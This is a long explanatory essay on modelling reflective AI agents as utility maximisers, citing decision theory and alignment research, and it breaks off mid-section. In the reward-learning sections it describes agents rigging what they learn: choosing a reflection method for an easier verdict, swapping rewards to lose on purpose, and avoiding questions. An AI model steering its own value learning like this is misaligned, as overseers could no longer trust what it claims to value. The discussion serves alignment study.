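# Can an AI that reflects on its own preferences be modelled as a utility maximiser, and what follows if it makes itself more coherent?

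## What it means to model an agent as a utility maximiser

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices depend on what it believes and wants. Its standard form, expected utility theory, describes an agent using probabilities for how likely each outcome is and utilities for how much the agent wants it. An expected utility maximiser always takes the option with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Economists model consumers and firms this way, and many philosophers treat the model as a standard of rational choice. It also shaped thinking in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably on human values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that alignment researchers have traditionally expected advanced AI systems to act as if they were expected utility maximisers, and criticises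 that expectation.

A utility maximiser has already settled what it wants. People often have not, and an AI system that can examine its own preferences may not have either. Reflection is an agent's reasoning about what its own preferences are or should be. Whether expected utility theory describes an agent while it reflects depends on what the theory requires of the agent.

Suppose an assistant books train tickets by comparing two trains at a time. If the prices differ by more than £20, it chooses the cheaper train; otherwise it chooses the faster one. Three trains run to the city where its user has a meeting.

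| Train | Price | Journey |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | £70 | 3 hours |
| Middle | £55 | 4 hours |
| Slow | £40 | 5 hours |

The assistant books the fast train over the middle one, which is £15 cheaper, and the middle train over the slow one, which is £15 cheaper still. But when it chooses between the fast and slow trains, it books the slow one because that saves £30, so its choices form a cycle. When the assistant reads back through its booking log, it notices the cycle and asks whether it matters.

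The pattern is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes a buyer whose preferences among three boxes of Christmas ornaments form the same kind of cycle, because a ball of a different colour decides each comparison.

### Preferences and utilities

A preference relation specifies which of any two options an agent prefers, if either. X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. Strict preference, X ≻ Y, means that X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. Indifference, X ∼ Y, means that both hold. The assistant's preferences are fast ≻ middle, middle ≻ slow, and slow ≻ fast.

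A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. No such function exists for the assistant's three trains, since it would need u(fast) > u(middle) > u(slow) > u(fast), which would make u(fast) greater than itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that, for a finite set of options, a utility function can represent a preference relation exactly when the relation is complete (the agent can compare any two options) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C).

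Utilities that record only the order of outcomes are not enough for decisions under risk. Suppose one gamble gives even chances of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of 0 and 5. The average utilities are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

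Decision theorists fix the distances between utilities by looking at choices between gambles, a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Suppose a second assistant has a consistent ranking, fast over middle over slow, and we set u(fast) = 1 and u(slow) = 0. We offer it a standby ticket that gives a seat on the fast train with probability p and on the slow train otherwise, and we raise p until the assistant is indifferent between this ticket and a guaranteed seat on the middle train. If that happens at p = 3/4, then u(middle) equals the expected utility of the standby ticket, which is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. In general, the expected utility of a lottery L that gives outcome Oₖ with probability pₖ is EU(L) = Σₖ pₖ u(Oₖ).

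### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

That calculation assumed that the second assistant values a gamble at its average utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern removed this assumption by placing conditions only on an agent's preferences. They proved that any agent meeting these conditions chooses between gambles as though it were comparing their average utilities. In the table, pA + (1−p)B stands for a lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise.

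| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A | The agent prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Comparisons chain together |
| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p, pA + (1−p)C ∼ B | Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between |
| Independence | If A ≽ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C for every C and p | Adding the same chance of the same third thing to both sides does not reverse a preference |

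Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that the agent would not accept even the smallest chance of them for a modest gain. Many people say they would never risk their lives for $10, yet they accept a small risk of death when they cross a road to pick up a $10 bill.

Independence has the better-known counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If the first preference is written as an inequality between expected utilities, subtracting 0.66 u($2,400) from both sides gives 0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0). The second preference reduces to the same inequality with the sign reversed. Neither choice looks foolish by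 itself, but no utility function can represent both as maximising expected utility.

The theorem covers a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries built from them, including lotteries whose prizes are lotteries. A preference relation over these satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. If the second assistant's scale ran from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, the middle train would score 4 instead of 0.75. These utilities therefore have no absolute level, and comparing one agent's numbers with another's is meaningless without further assumptions.

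The theorem does not show that an agent ought to satisfy the axioms. Defenders of the axioms argue for that separately, most famously with the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to an agent that breaks the axioms but together leave it with less of what it wants. The theorem also does not explain how an agent makes its choices, because "represents" means only that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. This makes "maximise expected utility" odd advice, since an agent that obeys the axioms is already maximising its own utility function and one that breaks them has none to maximise.

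### Four senses of "can be modelled"

Calling an agent a utility maximiser can mean any of four things: (1) some utility function fits the agent's past behaviour; (2) some utility function fits the comparisons the agent actually makes; (3) some utility function predicts the agent's future choices and is shorter than a list of those choices; or (4) the agent computes utilities internally and picks the option with the highest.

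Some utility function always fits an agent's record of choices. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, based an influential argument on this in 2018. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does after each possible history of the world. For any policy, we can define U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 if it does not. An agent that follows the policy earns 1 at every step, which is the most it can earn, so it maximises U. (If the agent's life can end, U must also make one departure from the policy forfeit all later utility, or the agent might depart once in order to survive and earn more.) The circular bookings fit a utility function of this kind too. Booking the slow train over the fast one on Wednesday scored 1 because that is what the assistant did. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point with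 whole histories, saying that an agent could always have a utility function that rates what actually happened above everything else.

Redescribing the options has the same effect. If we count "the slow train when the fast one was on offer" and "the slow train when the middle one was on offer" as different options, and split the other trains the same way, there are six options instead of three and the preferences no longer form a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if options can be redescribed without limit, expected utility theory becomes "effectively vacuous" as a standard an agent could fail to meet. It describes two responses. Some theorists restrict the descriptions, either by weighing fit against simplicity or by deciding which differences an agent may reasonably care about. Others accept the result and use the theory to organise what they know about an agent's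 beliefs and desires, not to evaluate the agent.

To test whether a utility function fits an agent's comparisons, we have to describe the options as the agent itself distinguishes them. If the assistant is comparing three trains, each with a price and a journey time, no utility function fits, by the contradiction above. If it regards paying a £30 premium as bad in itself, beyond the loss of the £30, then the six-option description may be the accurate one and a utility function may fit. The booking log is the same in both cases. The answer also depends on what counts as a preference. Economists commonly treat preferences as just dispositions to choose, which makes them automatically complete, because an agent that must choose will choose something. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgments that explain choices. On that view they can be incomplete, because an agent can be forced to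 choose between two trains without having judged either of them better.

Predicting an agent's behaviour is a more demanding test of a utility function than fitting behaviour already recorded, and a utility function can pass it to a degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe utilities to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The paper's score measures how unlikely it is that the relation between a system's behaviour and a given utility function is an accident. It is calculated by comparing the system with a family of models covering every level of competence at pursuing that utility function, so a policy that reliably does as badly as possible can score as high as one that does as well as possible.

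The assistant does moderately well here. Suppose we model it with a utility function that trades money against time at a constant rate. If the rate is above £15 an hour, the function correctly predicts that the assistant will choose the fast train over the middle one and the middle over the slow one, but wrongly predicts that it will choose the fast over the slow. If the rate is below £15, only the last prediction is correct. Modellers often allow for error by letting the agent choose each option with probability proportional to exp(β · EU), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. That does not help much, because the assistant books the slow train over the fast one every time, and with a rate above £15 the error model predicts this less than half the time. Simpler utility functions predict every booking on some routes: "faster is better" works where all the fares lie within £20 of one another,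 and "cheaper is better" works where every pair of fares differs by more than £20. So the assistant is a good utility maximiser on some routes and a poor one on others, while the £20 rule, which is not a utility function over trains, predicts its bookings on every route.

This sense differs from fitting the record because the utility function is shorter than a list of the agent's choices. A hundred trains make 4,950 pairs, so an agent whose choices follow no pattern takes 4,950 entries to describe, while a complete and transitive ranking takes only a hundred. With lotteries, the number of possible choices is infinite, but a hundred utilities still cover them all if the agent satisfies the axioms. Shah's function U is no shorter than the agent's policy, since it is the whole policy rewritten as ones and zeros. It can't be used to predict Thursday's booking, because writing it down requires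 already knowing what that booking will be.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) tests a version of this idea experimentally. It rates a policy as more goal-directed the more likely it is to result from drawing a reward function at random and solving for near-optimal behaviour, relative to drawing a policy at random. A stricter variant draws only sparse reward functions, which pay out in few states, so that doing well takes planning. In 10,000 small artificial environments with ten states and four actions each, simple classifiers learned to separate solved policies from random ones. The most informative feature was how often a policy stayed put in a loop, which the solved policies did less. The result supports the modest claim that one can measure, in toy settings, whether a policy behaves as if it had a goal, but it does not show that anything inside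 the policy represents that goal.

The remaining sense concerns what the agent's program computes. The booking assistant is not a maximiser in this sense, because its program applies a price threshold and compares journey times without giving each train a number and picking the higher one. Another program could make exactly the same bookings by scoring each train afresh according to which alternative is on offer and picking the higher score, and that program would be maximising something. A utility function represents the second assistant's preferences, but that assistant could choose from a printed list of favourite trains without computing any utilities.

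### The dispute over what goes on inside

Shah objected to an inference he thought people in AI safety were drawing from theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, that a very intelligent system will have coherent preferences, so it will maximise expected utility, so it will pursue goals in the way that makes people worry about advanced AI. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his objection as follows. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. Shah's examples include a robot that just twitches and an agent that always follows a fixed policy. The comment calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree with Shah. They argue that even an "agent"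 that does nothing maximises some utility function, and that stronger conclusions usually need extra assumptions, such as limits on which utility functions are allowed.

The argument depends on what counts as an outcome. Shah's function ranks entire histories, including the agent's own actions. If outcomes are only states of the world at a moment, such as which train the user is sitting on, his construction doesn't work, and an agent's behaviour may not maximise any utility function. Shah accepts that the theorem has more content in that setting, but he argues that we need a separate reason to assume an AI system cares about states of the world, because the theorem doesn't provide one.

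Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, raises a different objection. She argues that an agent is not coherent just because an observer can find some utility function that fits its sequence of actions. Coherence depends on how the agent's behaviour fits the preferences and beliefs it actually has. She imagines a creature called Alex, twitching on the ground. Under Shah's construction, Alex counts as coherent because it can be described as wanting exactly those twitches. But suppose Alex is twitching because its real preferences conflict. If Alex can notice the conflict and correct it, its behaviour will change, however coherent the twitching looked from outside.

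In her second case, two cars are parked in driveways with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit and talk. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will accept the other's plan. Both cars are stationary, but the difference in what the couples want gives a reason to expect the second car to drive off eventually.

Grace also gives a software example similar to the train assistant. Assistant-Bot buys its user a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for restricting it to evenings. It ends up paying $6 a week for a membership whose morning classes its user can't attend. Some utility function fits even this behaviour. But if Assistant-Bot wants its user to have a gym, a better gym and more money, and weights these wants differently in different comparisons, then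 it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards. Grace thinks this gives such systems a reason to reform, and she predicts how reform would change their behaviour.

Her reply works only if there is a fact about which preferences an agent has internally. In a footnote, she grants that "preferences" may be a misleading word for whatever drives an incoherent agent, and suggests "decision criteria" instead. For example, an agent might have criteria for choosing X over Y and Y over Z that imply nothing about how it chooses between Z and X. She thinks that whether a piece of internal machinery counts as a preference would depend on something like whether it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances.

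Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected to that footnote in the comments under Grace's post on the forum LessWrong. He pointed out that a tendency to produce certain actions is behaviour, so her internal account of preference relies on the kind of definition that Shah had shown to be empty. He did not call Grace's claim false, but said he did not know what it meant for a real agent to be a coherent expected utility maximiser internally, and did not think anyone else knew either. He compared the idea to health points in video games. Characters die when their points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about health points in such games, but it would not follow that living people have them. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a proof that good triage requires something like health points would be a big advance in medicine. Ngo agreed that the number might help a doctor decide whom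 to treat first, but thought it would not help someone design an artificial liver, and designing or understanding a mind seemed to him more like designing the liver.

The train assistant partly supports both Grace and Ngo. Grace is right that two programs with identical booking logs can differ in ways that affect what they do next, and anyone who reads the code can see the difference. But reading the code does not settle what the assistant prefers. The £20 rule could express a love of speed that a spending limit overrides, a dislike of large premiums, or three separate preferences that happen to form a circle. All three readings fit the same code, but they differ on whether the assistant has made a mistake. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about attempts to find goals by probing the internal states of AI models. Such probes assume that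 a researcher can list the possible goals in advance, and the paper argues that they measure how well a formal model fits a system. On present evidence, Ngo's objection holds for most real agents, because the internal sense is clear for a program written to compute utilities and much less clear for anything else.

### What the theorem takes as given

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof begins with a set of options and a preference relation over that set. Both must be specified before the axioms can hold or fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences states that every preference relation ranges over a specified set of alternatives. For this theorem, the set is very large. An agent that cares about three trains must also have preferences over every lottery that assigns probabilities to those trains, and over lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries.

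The preference relation does not represent change over time. If the assistant ranks the trains one way on Monday and, after thinking it over, another way on Friday, the theorem applies to each ranking separately, and neither ranking includes the thinking that led from the first to the second.

Questioning its circular preferences could lead the assistant to change either the set of options or the preference relation. It might decide that the slow train is a different option when the alternative costs £30 more, which changes the set of options. It might decide that one of its three comparisons was wrong, which changes the relation. Or it might find that it has no view on fast against slow, only a rule that returned an answer. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes such gaps by how an agent could fill them. The agent can fill some gaps in exactly one way, typically because it already has a complete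 relation and only needs to discover it by introspection or inference. It can fill others in several ways, so nothing yet determines what it will come to prefer. There are also gaps it cannot fill. A utility function does not distinguish between the first two cases, because once a ranking satisfies the axioms, the numbers represent it equally well whether the assistant discovered it or made it up.

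## Reflection as finding out what one already prefers

Reflection fits expected utility theory most easily if the agent already has a complete and fixed utility function, does not know what it is, and gets evidence about it by thinking. The train assistant would then have a settled view about money and time, its £20 rule would be a rough guess at that view, and at least one of its three circular comparisons would be a mistake.

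Many everyday changes of preference look like this. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) distinguishes changes that come from learning about the world from fundamental changes in what someone wants. A person who wants to write a philosophy book that fills a gap may come to prefer writing an introduction to preference change after learning that few exist, although the underlying want is the same. Strohmaier and Messerli believe that fundamental changes happen too, while a more traditional view holds that only our information ever changes. The discovery reading extends the traditional view to include information the agent lacks about itself.

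### What reflection is worth

Suppose the assistant has narrowed its choice to the fast train, A, and the slow train, B. It knows the fares and journey times, but it has two hypotheses about its own utility function.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Utility of A (fast) | Utility of B (slow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cares mainly about speed | 0.6 | 10 | 0 |
| It cares mainly about money | 0.4 | 0 | 8 |

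If the assistant has to book now, it can weight each train's utility under each hypothesis by the probability of that hypothesis. A is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and B is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, so it books A. If it can first reflect until it knows which hypothesis is true, it will book A in the speed case and B in the money case, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. Reflection is therefore worth 9.2 − 6 = 3.2, all of which comes from the 40% of cases in which the assistant would otherwise have booked the wrong train. It should accept any delay that reduces its expected utility by less than 3.2.

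For hypotheses i with probabilities pᵢ and utility functions uᵢ, the value of complete reflection is

Σᵢ pᵢ maxₓ uᵢ(x) − maxₓ Σᵢ pᵢ uᵢ(x).

The value of reflection is never negative, since an agent that has learned its utility function can still choose the option it would have chosen without that knowledge. Fallible reflection is worth less. If the assistant reaches the right hypothesis 80% of the time, whichever one is true, following its conclusion is worth 0.8 × 9.2 = 7.36, and reflection is worth only 1.36. Below about 65% accuracy, reflection is worth nothing, because the assistant would do better to book A whatever it concluded.

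All of this fits within expected utility theory. We can treat an outcome as a pair consisting of the train the assistant takes and the true hypothesis about what the assistant cares about. The pair "fast train, cares about speed" scores 10, and "fast train, cares about money" scores 0. An assistant that is unsure of its utility function over trains can be quite sure of its utility function over these pairs, and it maximises the expected value of the latter.

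The assistant also does not have to discover everything about what it values. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers an agent with two possible actions. One leads to a single known world, and the other to a complicated probability distribution over many worlds. A vast number of utility functions over those worlds are possible, but the decision depends on only two numbers, the value of the single world and the expected value of the distribution.

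### Comparing two utility scales

The calculation assumes that the 10 on the first scale and the 8 on the second are in the same units. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't justify this assumption, because under it the zero and the unit of each utility function can be chosen freely. If we double the utilities under the money hypothesis, to 0 and 16, they still represent the same preferences. But now A is worth 6 and B is worth 6.4, so the assistant books B, and complete reflection is worth 12.4 − 6.4 = 6 instead of 3.2.

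Computer scientists encountered this problem when writing programs that make decisions for a user whose utility function is unknown. Craig Boutilier calls the average over possible utility functions "expected expected utility" and warns about how sensitive decisions based on it are.

We can try to give the common unit a meaning with the method that fixed the value of the middle train. We vary the assistant's confidence p in the speed hypothesis, rather than the chance of a seat, and ask at what level it would be indifferent between A and B. With utilities of 10 and 8, it is indifferent when 10p = 8(1 − p), which gives a confidence of 4/9, or about 44%. With utilities of 10 and 16, it is indifferent at about 62%. So a fact about the assistant determines which scaling is right, provided that it has preferences between gambles on what it will turn out to value.

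That is a lot to assume, because an agent could have two clear candidate rankings of trains and no view about how confident it should be before acting on one of them. It could instead adopt a convention, such as making each scale run from 0 to 1. A would then be worth 0.6 now and reflection would be worth 0.4, but another convention could give a different answer. The difficulty disappears once the assistant knows which hypothesis is true, because it no longer has to average. Until then, it affects what the assistant should do and how long it should keep reflecting, which are the two things the calculation was meant to settle.

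### When reflection is learning

So far the probability of each conclusion has been the same however the assistant reflects. Suppose instead that it can reflect in two ways. One is to work through all its past bookings in order, which leads it to conclude with probability 0.6 that it cares mainly about speed. The other is to start with the occasions when it paid extra for a faster train, which leads it to the same conclusion with probability 0.9. If it judges the result by whichever utility function it ends up with, the second way is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8, compared with 9.2 for the first. It therefore has a reason to choose the second way, and would give up as much as 0.6 in expected utility to do so, because a speed-lover's preferences are easier to satisfy.

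An agent that was finding out a fact would have no such reason. If the probability that the assistant cares mainly about speed is 0.6, choosing a different way to reflect cannot raise it. A method that returns "speed" 90% of the time must then be wrong at least 30% of the time. At best, it is right in every speed case and a quarter of the money cases, so it is worth at most 0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.8. If its conclusions are unrelated to the truth, following them is worth 0.54 × 10 + 0.04 × 8 = 5.72, which is less than booking A without reflecting. The assistant gets the figure of 9.8 only if it lets the conclusion determine its utility function instead of treating the conclusion as evidence.

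*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction precise for agents that learn a reward function while also trying to maximise it. Here, a reward function gives a number to each complete history of the agent's actions and observations. A learning process ρ gives a probability P(R | h, ρ) to each reward function R after a complete history h. Since the history includes the agent's own actions, the agent may be able to affect what it "learns".

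Their first condition uses e(h) = Σ P(R | h, ρ) R, the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities at the end of a history h. A learning process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the expected value of e(h) is the same for every policy the agent could follow, and riggable otherwise. Applied to reflection, the condition requires that the expected verdict not depend on how the agent chooses to reflect. The assistant's process is riggable, because its expected verdict weights the two utility functions 0.6 and 0.4 if it reflects one way, and 0.9 and 0.1 if it reflects the other way.

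A process is uninfluenceable if the environment fixes the probability of each reward function, independently of anything the agent does, and the history serves only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. In symbols, P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summing over the possible environments μ. This condition is stronger than unriggability, so every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

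Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who is choosing between banking and medicine and treats one parent's answer as final. The child gets a reward of 10 for being a banker if banking is the right career, and a reward of 1 for being a doctor if medicine is the right career.

| What the child believes | What choosing a parent does | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Nothing, since both would reveal the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
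| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | It can change the answer but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | It decides the answer | Riggable |

In the middle row, no fact about the parents determines the right career. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking either parent makes the career that parent names the right one for certain.

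The weaker condition rules out pushing the odds towards an easy verdict, but it allows another kind of manipulation. In a second example, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. The chance of each reward function stays at one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Similarly, the assistant could keep a 60% chance of concluding "speed" while reaching that conclusion on the wrong occasions, so an unchanging expected verdict, though necessary for reflection to be learning, is not enough.

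We may not be able to tell the difference from behaviour alone. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has the same expected verdicts, and so the same optimal behaviour, as some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments. For the parents who answer independently, the equivalent process uses strange reward functions. If both would say "banker", the true function is 1.5 times the banker function minus half the doctor function. If they would disagree, it is half the banker function plus half the doctor function. After the mother says "banker", the child thinks these two cases are equally likely, and the average of the two functions is exactly the banker function. We can therefore describe this child as learning about a fixed fact, although nobody would have proposed those mixtures as the child's real values. Being free to redescribe things in this way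 is also what made it easy to fit a utility function to any record of choices.

### The costs of steering

A riggable process can lead an agent to make choices that are worse under every reward function it is considering. In the earlier example, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right, asking the father scores higher under either reward function. The child still asks the mother, because doing so yields 10 − 1 = 9 under the banker function, while asking the father yields only 1 under the doctor function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent optimising an unriggable process never makes such a choice, and that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would lead the agent to make one.

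Relabelling matters for the train assistant as well. If we add 4 to both utilities under the money hypothesis, A scores 4 and B scores 12 there, and the preferences are unchanged. The first way of reflecting is now worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 12 = 10.8, and the second is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 12 = 10.2, so the assistant is now tempted to reflect the first way. For an assistant that treats its conclusions as evidence, the extra 4 adds 1.6 to the value of every plan, so its choice of plan stays the same. A learner needs only a common unit to compare its hypotheses, but an agent that can choose its conclusion also needs a common zero, which neither ranking provides.

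The paper's experiments illustrate steering with a simulated agent on a 4 × 3 grid. The agent could walk to its father, its mother, a pile of money worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step. The researchers counted the mother's answer as correct. They compared a standard agent, which adopted the first answer it received, with a "counterfactual" agent, which aimed at whatever the mother would have told it had it gone straight to her.

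| Possible answers | What the standard agent did | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asked the mother what it already knew, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoided asking and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asked the father, who was nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
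| Both the same, either equally likely | Asked the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the most worrying case for reflection. The agent could predict that either parent would say "doctor", but until it asked, it counted itself as half banker and half doctor, so by its own reckoning it did better by never asking. An assistant could avoid thinking about its preferences for the same reason. These toy simulations have a correct answer built in, so they illustrate the definitions but don't show how often real systems would behave this way.

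The counterfactual agent is one example of a general repair. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing about the original message by doing so. Applying the repair to the train assistant would mean choosing one method of reflection as the default and having the assistant find out what that method would conclude. The second method would then be useful only as evidence about the first.

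The repair needs a default, and the candidate utility functions do not provide one. The paper acknowledges a related drawback: a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so they must work out a great deal in advance to make it uninfluenceable. An agent that improves its idea of good reflection while reflecting faces much the same problem.

### Revising values by thinking

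Another problem with the figure of 3.2 is that the calculation treats the result of reflection as a new observation, like a parent's answer, but an agent that only thinks may observe nothing new. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) point out in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that probability theory assumes agents know all the logical consequences of their beliefs. If the assistant's code and memories imply that it cares about speed, an ideal reasoner with access to both would already know this, and further thought would be worth nothing.

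Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) offers a way to relax this assumption. It argues against what Demski calls reductive utility. On this view, an agent's beliefs are about possible worlds, each a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a utility function gives each world a number that a computer could calculate to any accuracy from a description of the world. If the agent cares about beauty, its utility function must be able to calculate how beautiful a world is from a list of particle positions. Under reductive utility, an agent that knows every fact about the world has no uncertainty left about what it values.

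The computability requirement excludes some preferences that are easy to state. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. We can write its future as a string of digits, with a 1 on the day it presses the button and a 0 on every other day. A program that reads the string can output 10 when it finds a 1. If the string is all zeros, the program reads forever and never outputs −10, because no finite stretch of zeros rules out a later 1.

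Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who developed it in the 1960s. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, an agent has preferences between propositions, such as "it rains" or "I take the fast train", which Demski also calls events. Each proposition X that the agent considers possible has a probability P(X) and a desirability U(X). As *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, sets it out, U(X) = v(X)/P(X), where both v and P add up across propositions that cannot be true together. For two such propositions this gives

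U(X or Y) = [P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

The desirability of "X or Y" is thus an average of the desirabilities of X and Y, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the assistant thinks it is equally likely to book A or B, whichever hypothesis about its values is true. Then "I book A" has probability 0.5 and divides into "I book A and care mainly about speed", with probability 0.3 and desirability 10, and "I book A and care mainly about money", with probability 0.2 and desirability 0. The desirability of "I book A" is (0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0)/0.5 = 6, as before. The assistant could divide each part further, for example by whether the train is crowded, but it never has to reach a complete world. The Jeffrey–Bolker axioms assume that any proposition can be divided further, so complete worlds need not exist in the framework.

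The statistician Leonard Savage's older framework separates acts from the states of the world that their results depend on, and gives probabilities only to the states. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objects that an agent modelled this way cannot have beliefs about its own choices, and must also rank acts that it considers impossible. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, "I will book A" and "I will conclude tomorrow that I care mainly about speed" are propositions like any other.

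This allows another kind of steering. Suppose the assistant regards booking A as a sign that it cares about speed, so that the two parts of "I book A" have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. The desirability of "I book A" rises to 8, although the assistant has learned nothing about itself. Evidential decision theory recommends choosing by that number, while causal decision theory adjusts the probabilities to reflect what the choice would cause. The framework is compatible with both rules.

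Demski argues that an agent of this kind needs only a way to update its expectations, and that this can be easy even when no program could compute the utility of a whole world. Take the button again, and suppose the agent gives a probability of 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on, halving each time, with 1/2 left for never pressing it. Its expected utility starts at 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it ever will falls to 1/3 and its expected utility to −3.3, and after two days they fall to 1/5 and −6. Each step is simple arithmetic. (An agent that could act on these numbers would press the button at once.)

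Demski models revision by thought alone using logical induction, a theory of reasoners who have not yet worked out everything that follows from what they know. Everitt and colleagues hope it can be the basis for decisions such as how to bet on the 50th digit of π before calculating it. In Demski's summary of the central idea, a reasoner may revise its expectations in any way, so long as they are not too easy to exploit with a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. An assistant could then value A at 6, think for an hour, and value it at 8 without having observed anything. Its utility becomes an uncertain quantity that it estimates, like the digit of π, rather than a function it has to evaluate.

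Demski acknowledges that logical induction does not guarantee that an agent will reach the truth about questions no program can settle, such as whether it will ever stop procrastinating. If delay has some real benefit, the agent could put off pressing the button forever while always expecting to press it soon. Similarly, an agent could keep postponing action forever because it always expects to finish reflecting soon.

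A review published with Demski's post agrees that tying values to fundamental physics is a problem, since an agent's theory of physics may change, but calls the Jeffrey–Bolker framework a hint of a solution at best. A full solution would have to explain which language the propositions are in and how observations should change their desirability. The reviewer also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions. Expectations can be uncomputable too. If a randomly chosen program controls the button by halting or not halting, no computer can calculate the probability that the button is ever pressed. The objection that the framework is incomplete matters more here, because a theory of reflection has to explain which revisions are improvements, and resistance to exploitation only rules out some of the bad ones.

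Demski's version keeps much of the standard model. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the agent still has probabilities, ranks its options by expected value, and has to keep its values consistent when it divides a proposition into parts. The link between preferences and beliefs is somewhat looser, because preferences that satisfy Bolker's axioms do not determine a single probability function, as Steele and Stefánsson explain in *Notes to Decision Theory*. Logical induction weakens the model further, because an agent that is still thinking need not be exactly coherent at any moment.

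The largest change is that the agent may not already have a utility function for reflection to discover. In the calculation that gave 3.2, one of two utility functions was already the assistant's own, and reflection revealed which. Demski's agent has current expectations and limits on how it may revise them, but the framework doesn't require that a finished utility function exist for those expectations to approach. If an assistant's estimate for the fast train moves from 6 to 8, it may be getting closer to a preference it already had, or it may be forming a new one.

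## Reflection as making or interpreting preferences

Suppose the train assistant searches its code and memories for an exchange rate between money and time, and finds only the £20 rule and a log of bookings. It can still ask what those bookings were for. Nothing inside the assistant made any answer true beforehand, so if it accepts an answer and acts on it, it will have partly created the preference it was looking for.

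### Reading a goal into past behaviour

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher who posts as tsvibt, proposes in *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (tsvibt, 2022) that people get many of their values this way. He calls this the FIAT hypothesis, for "fictitious imputed adopted telos", where a telos is an aim.

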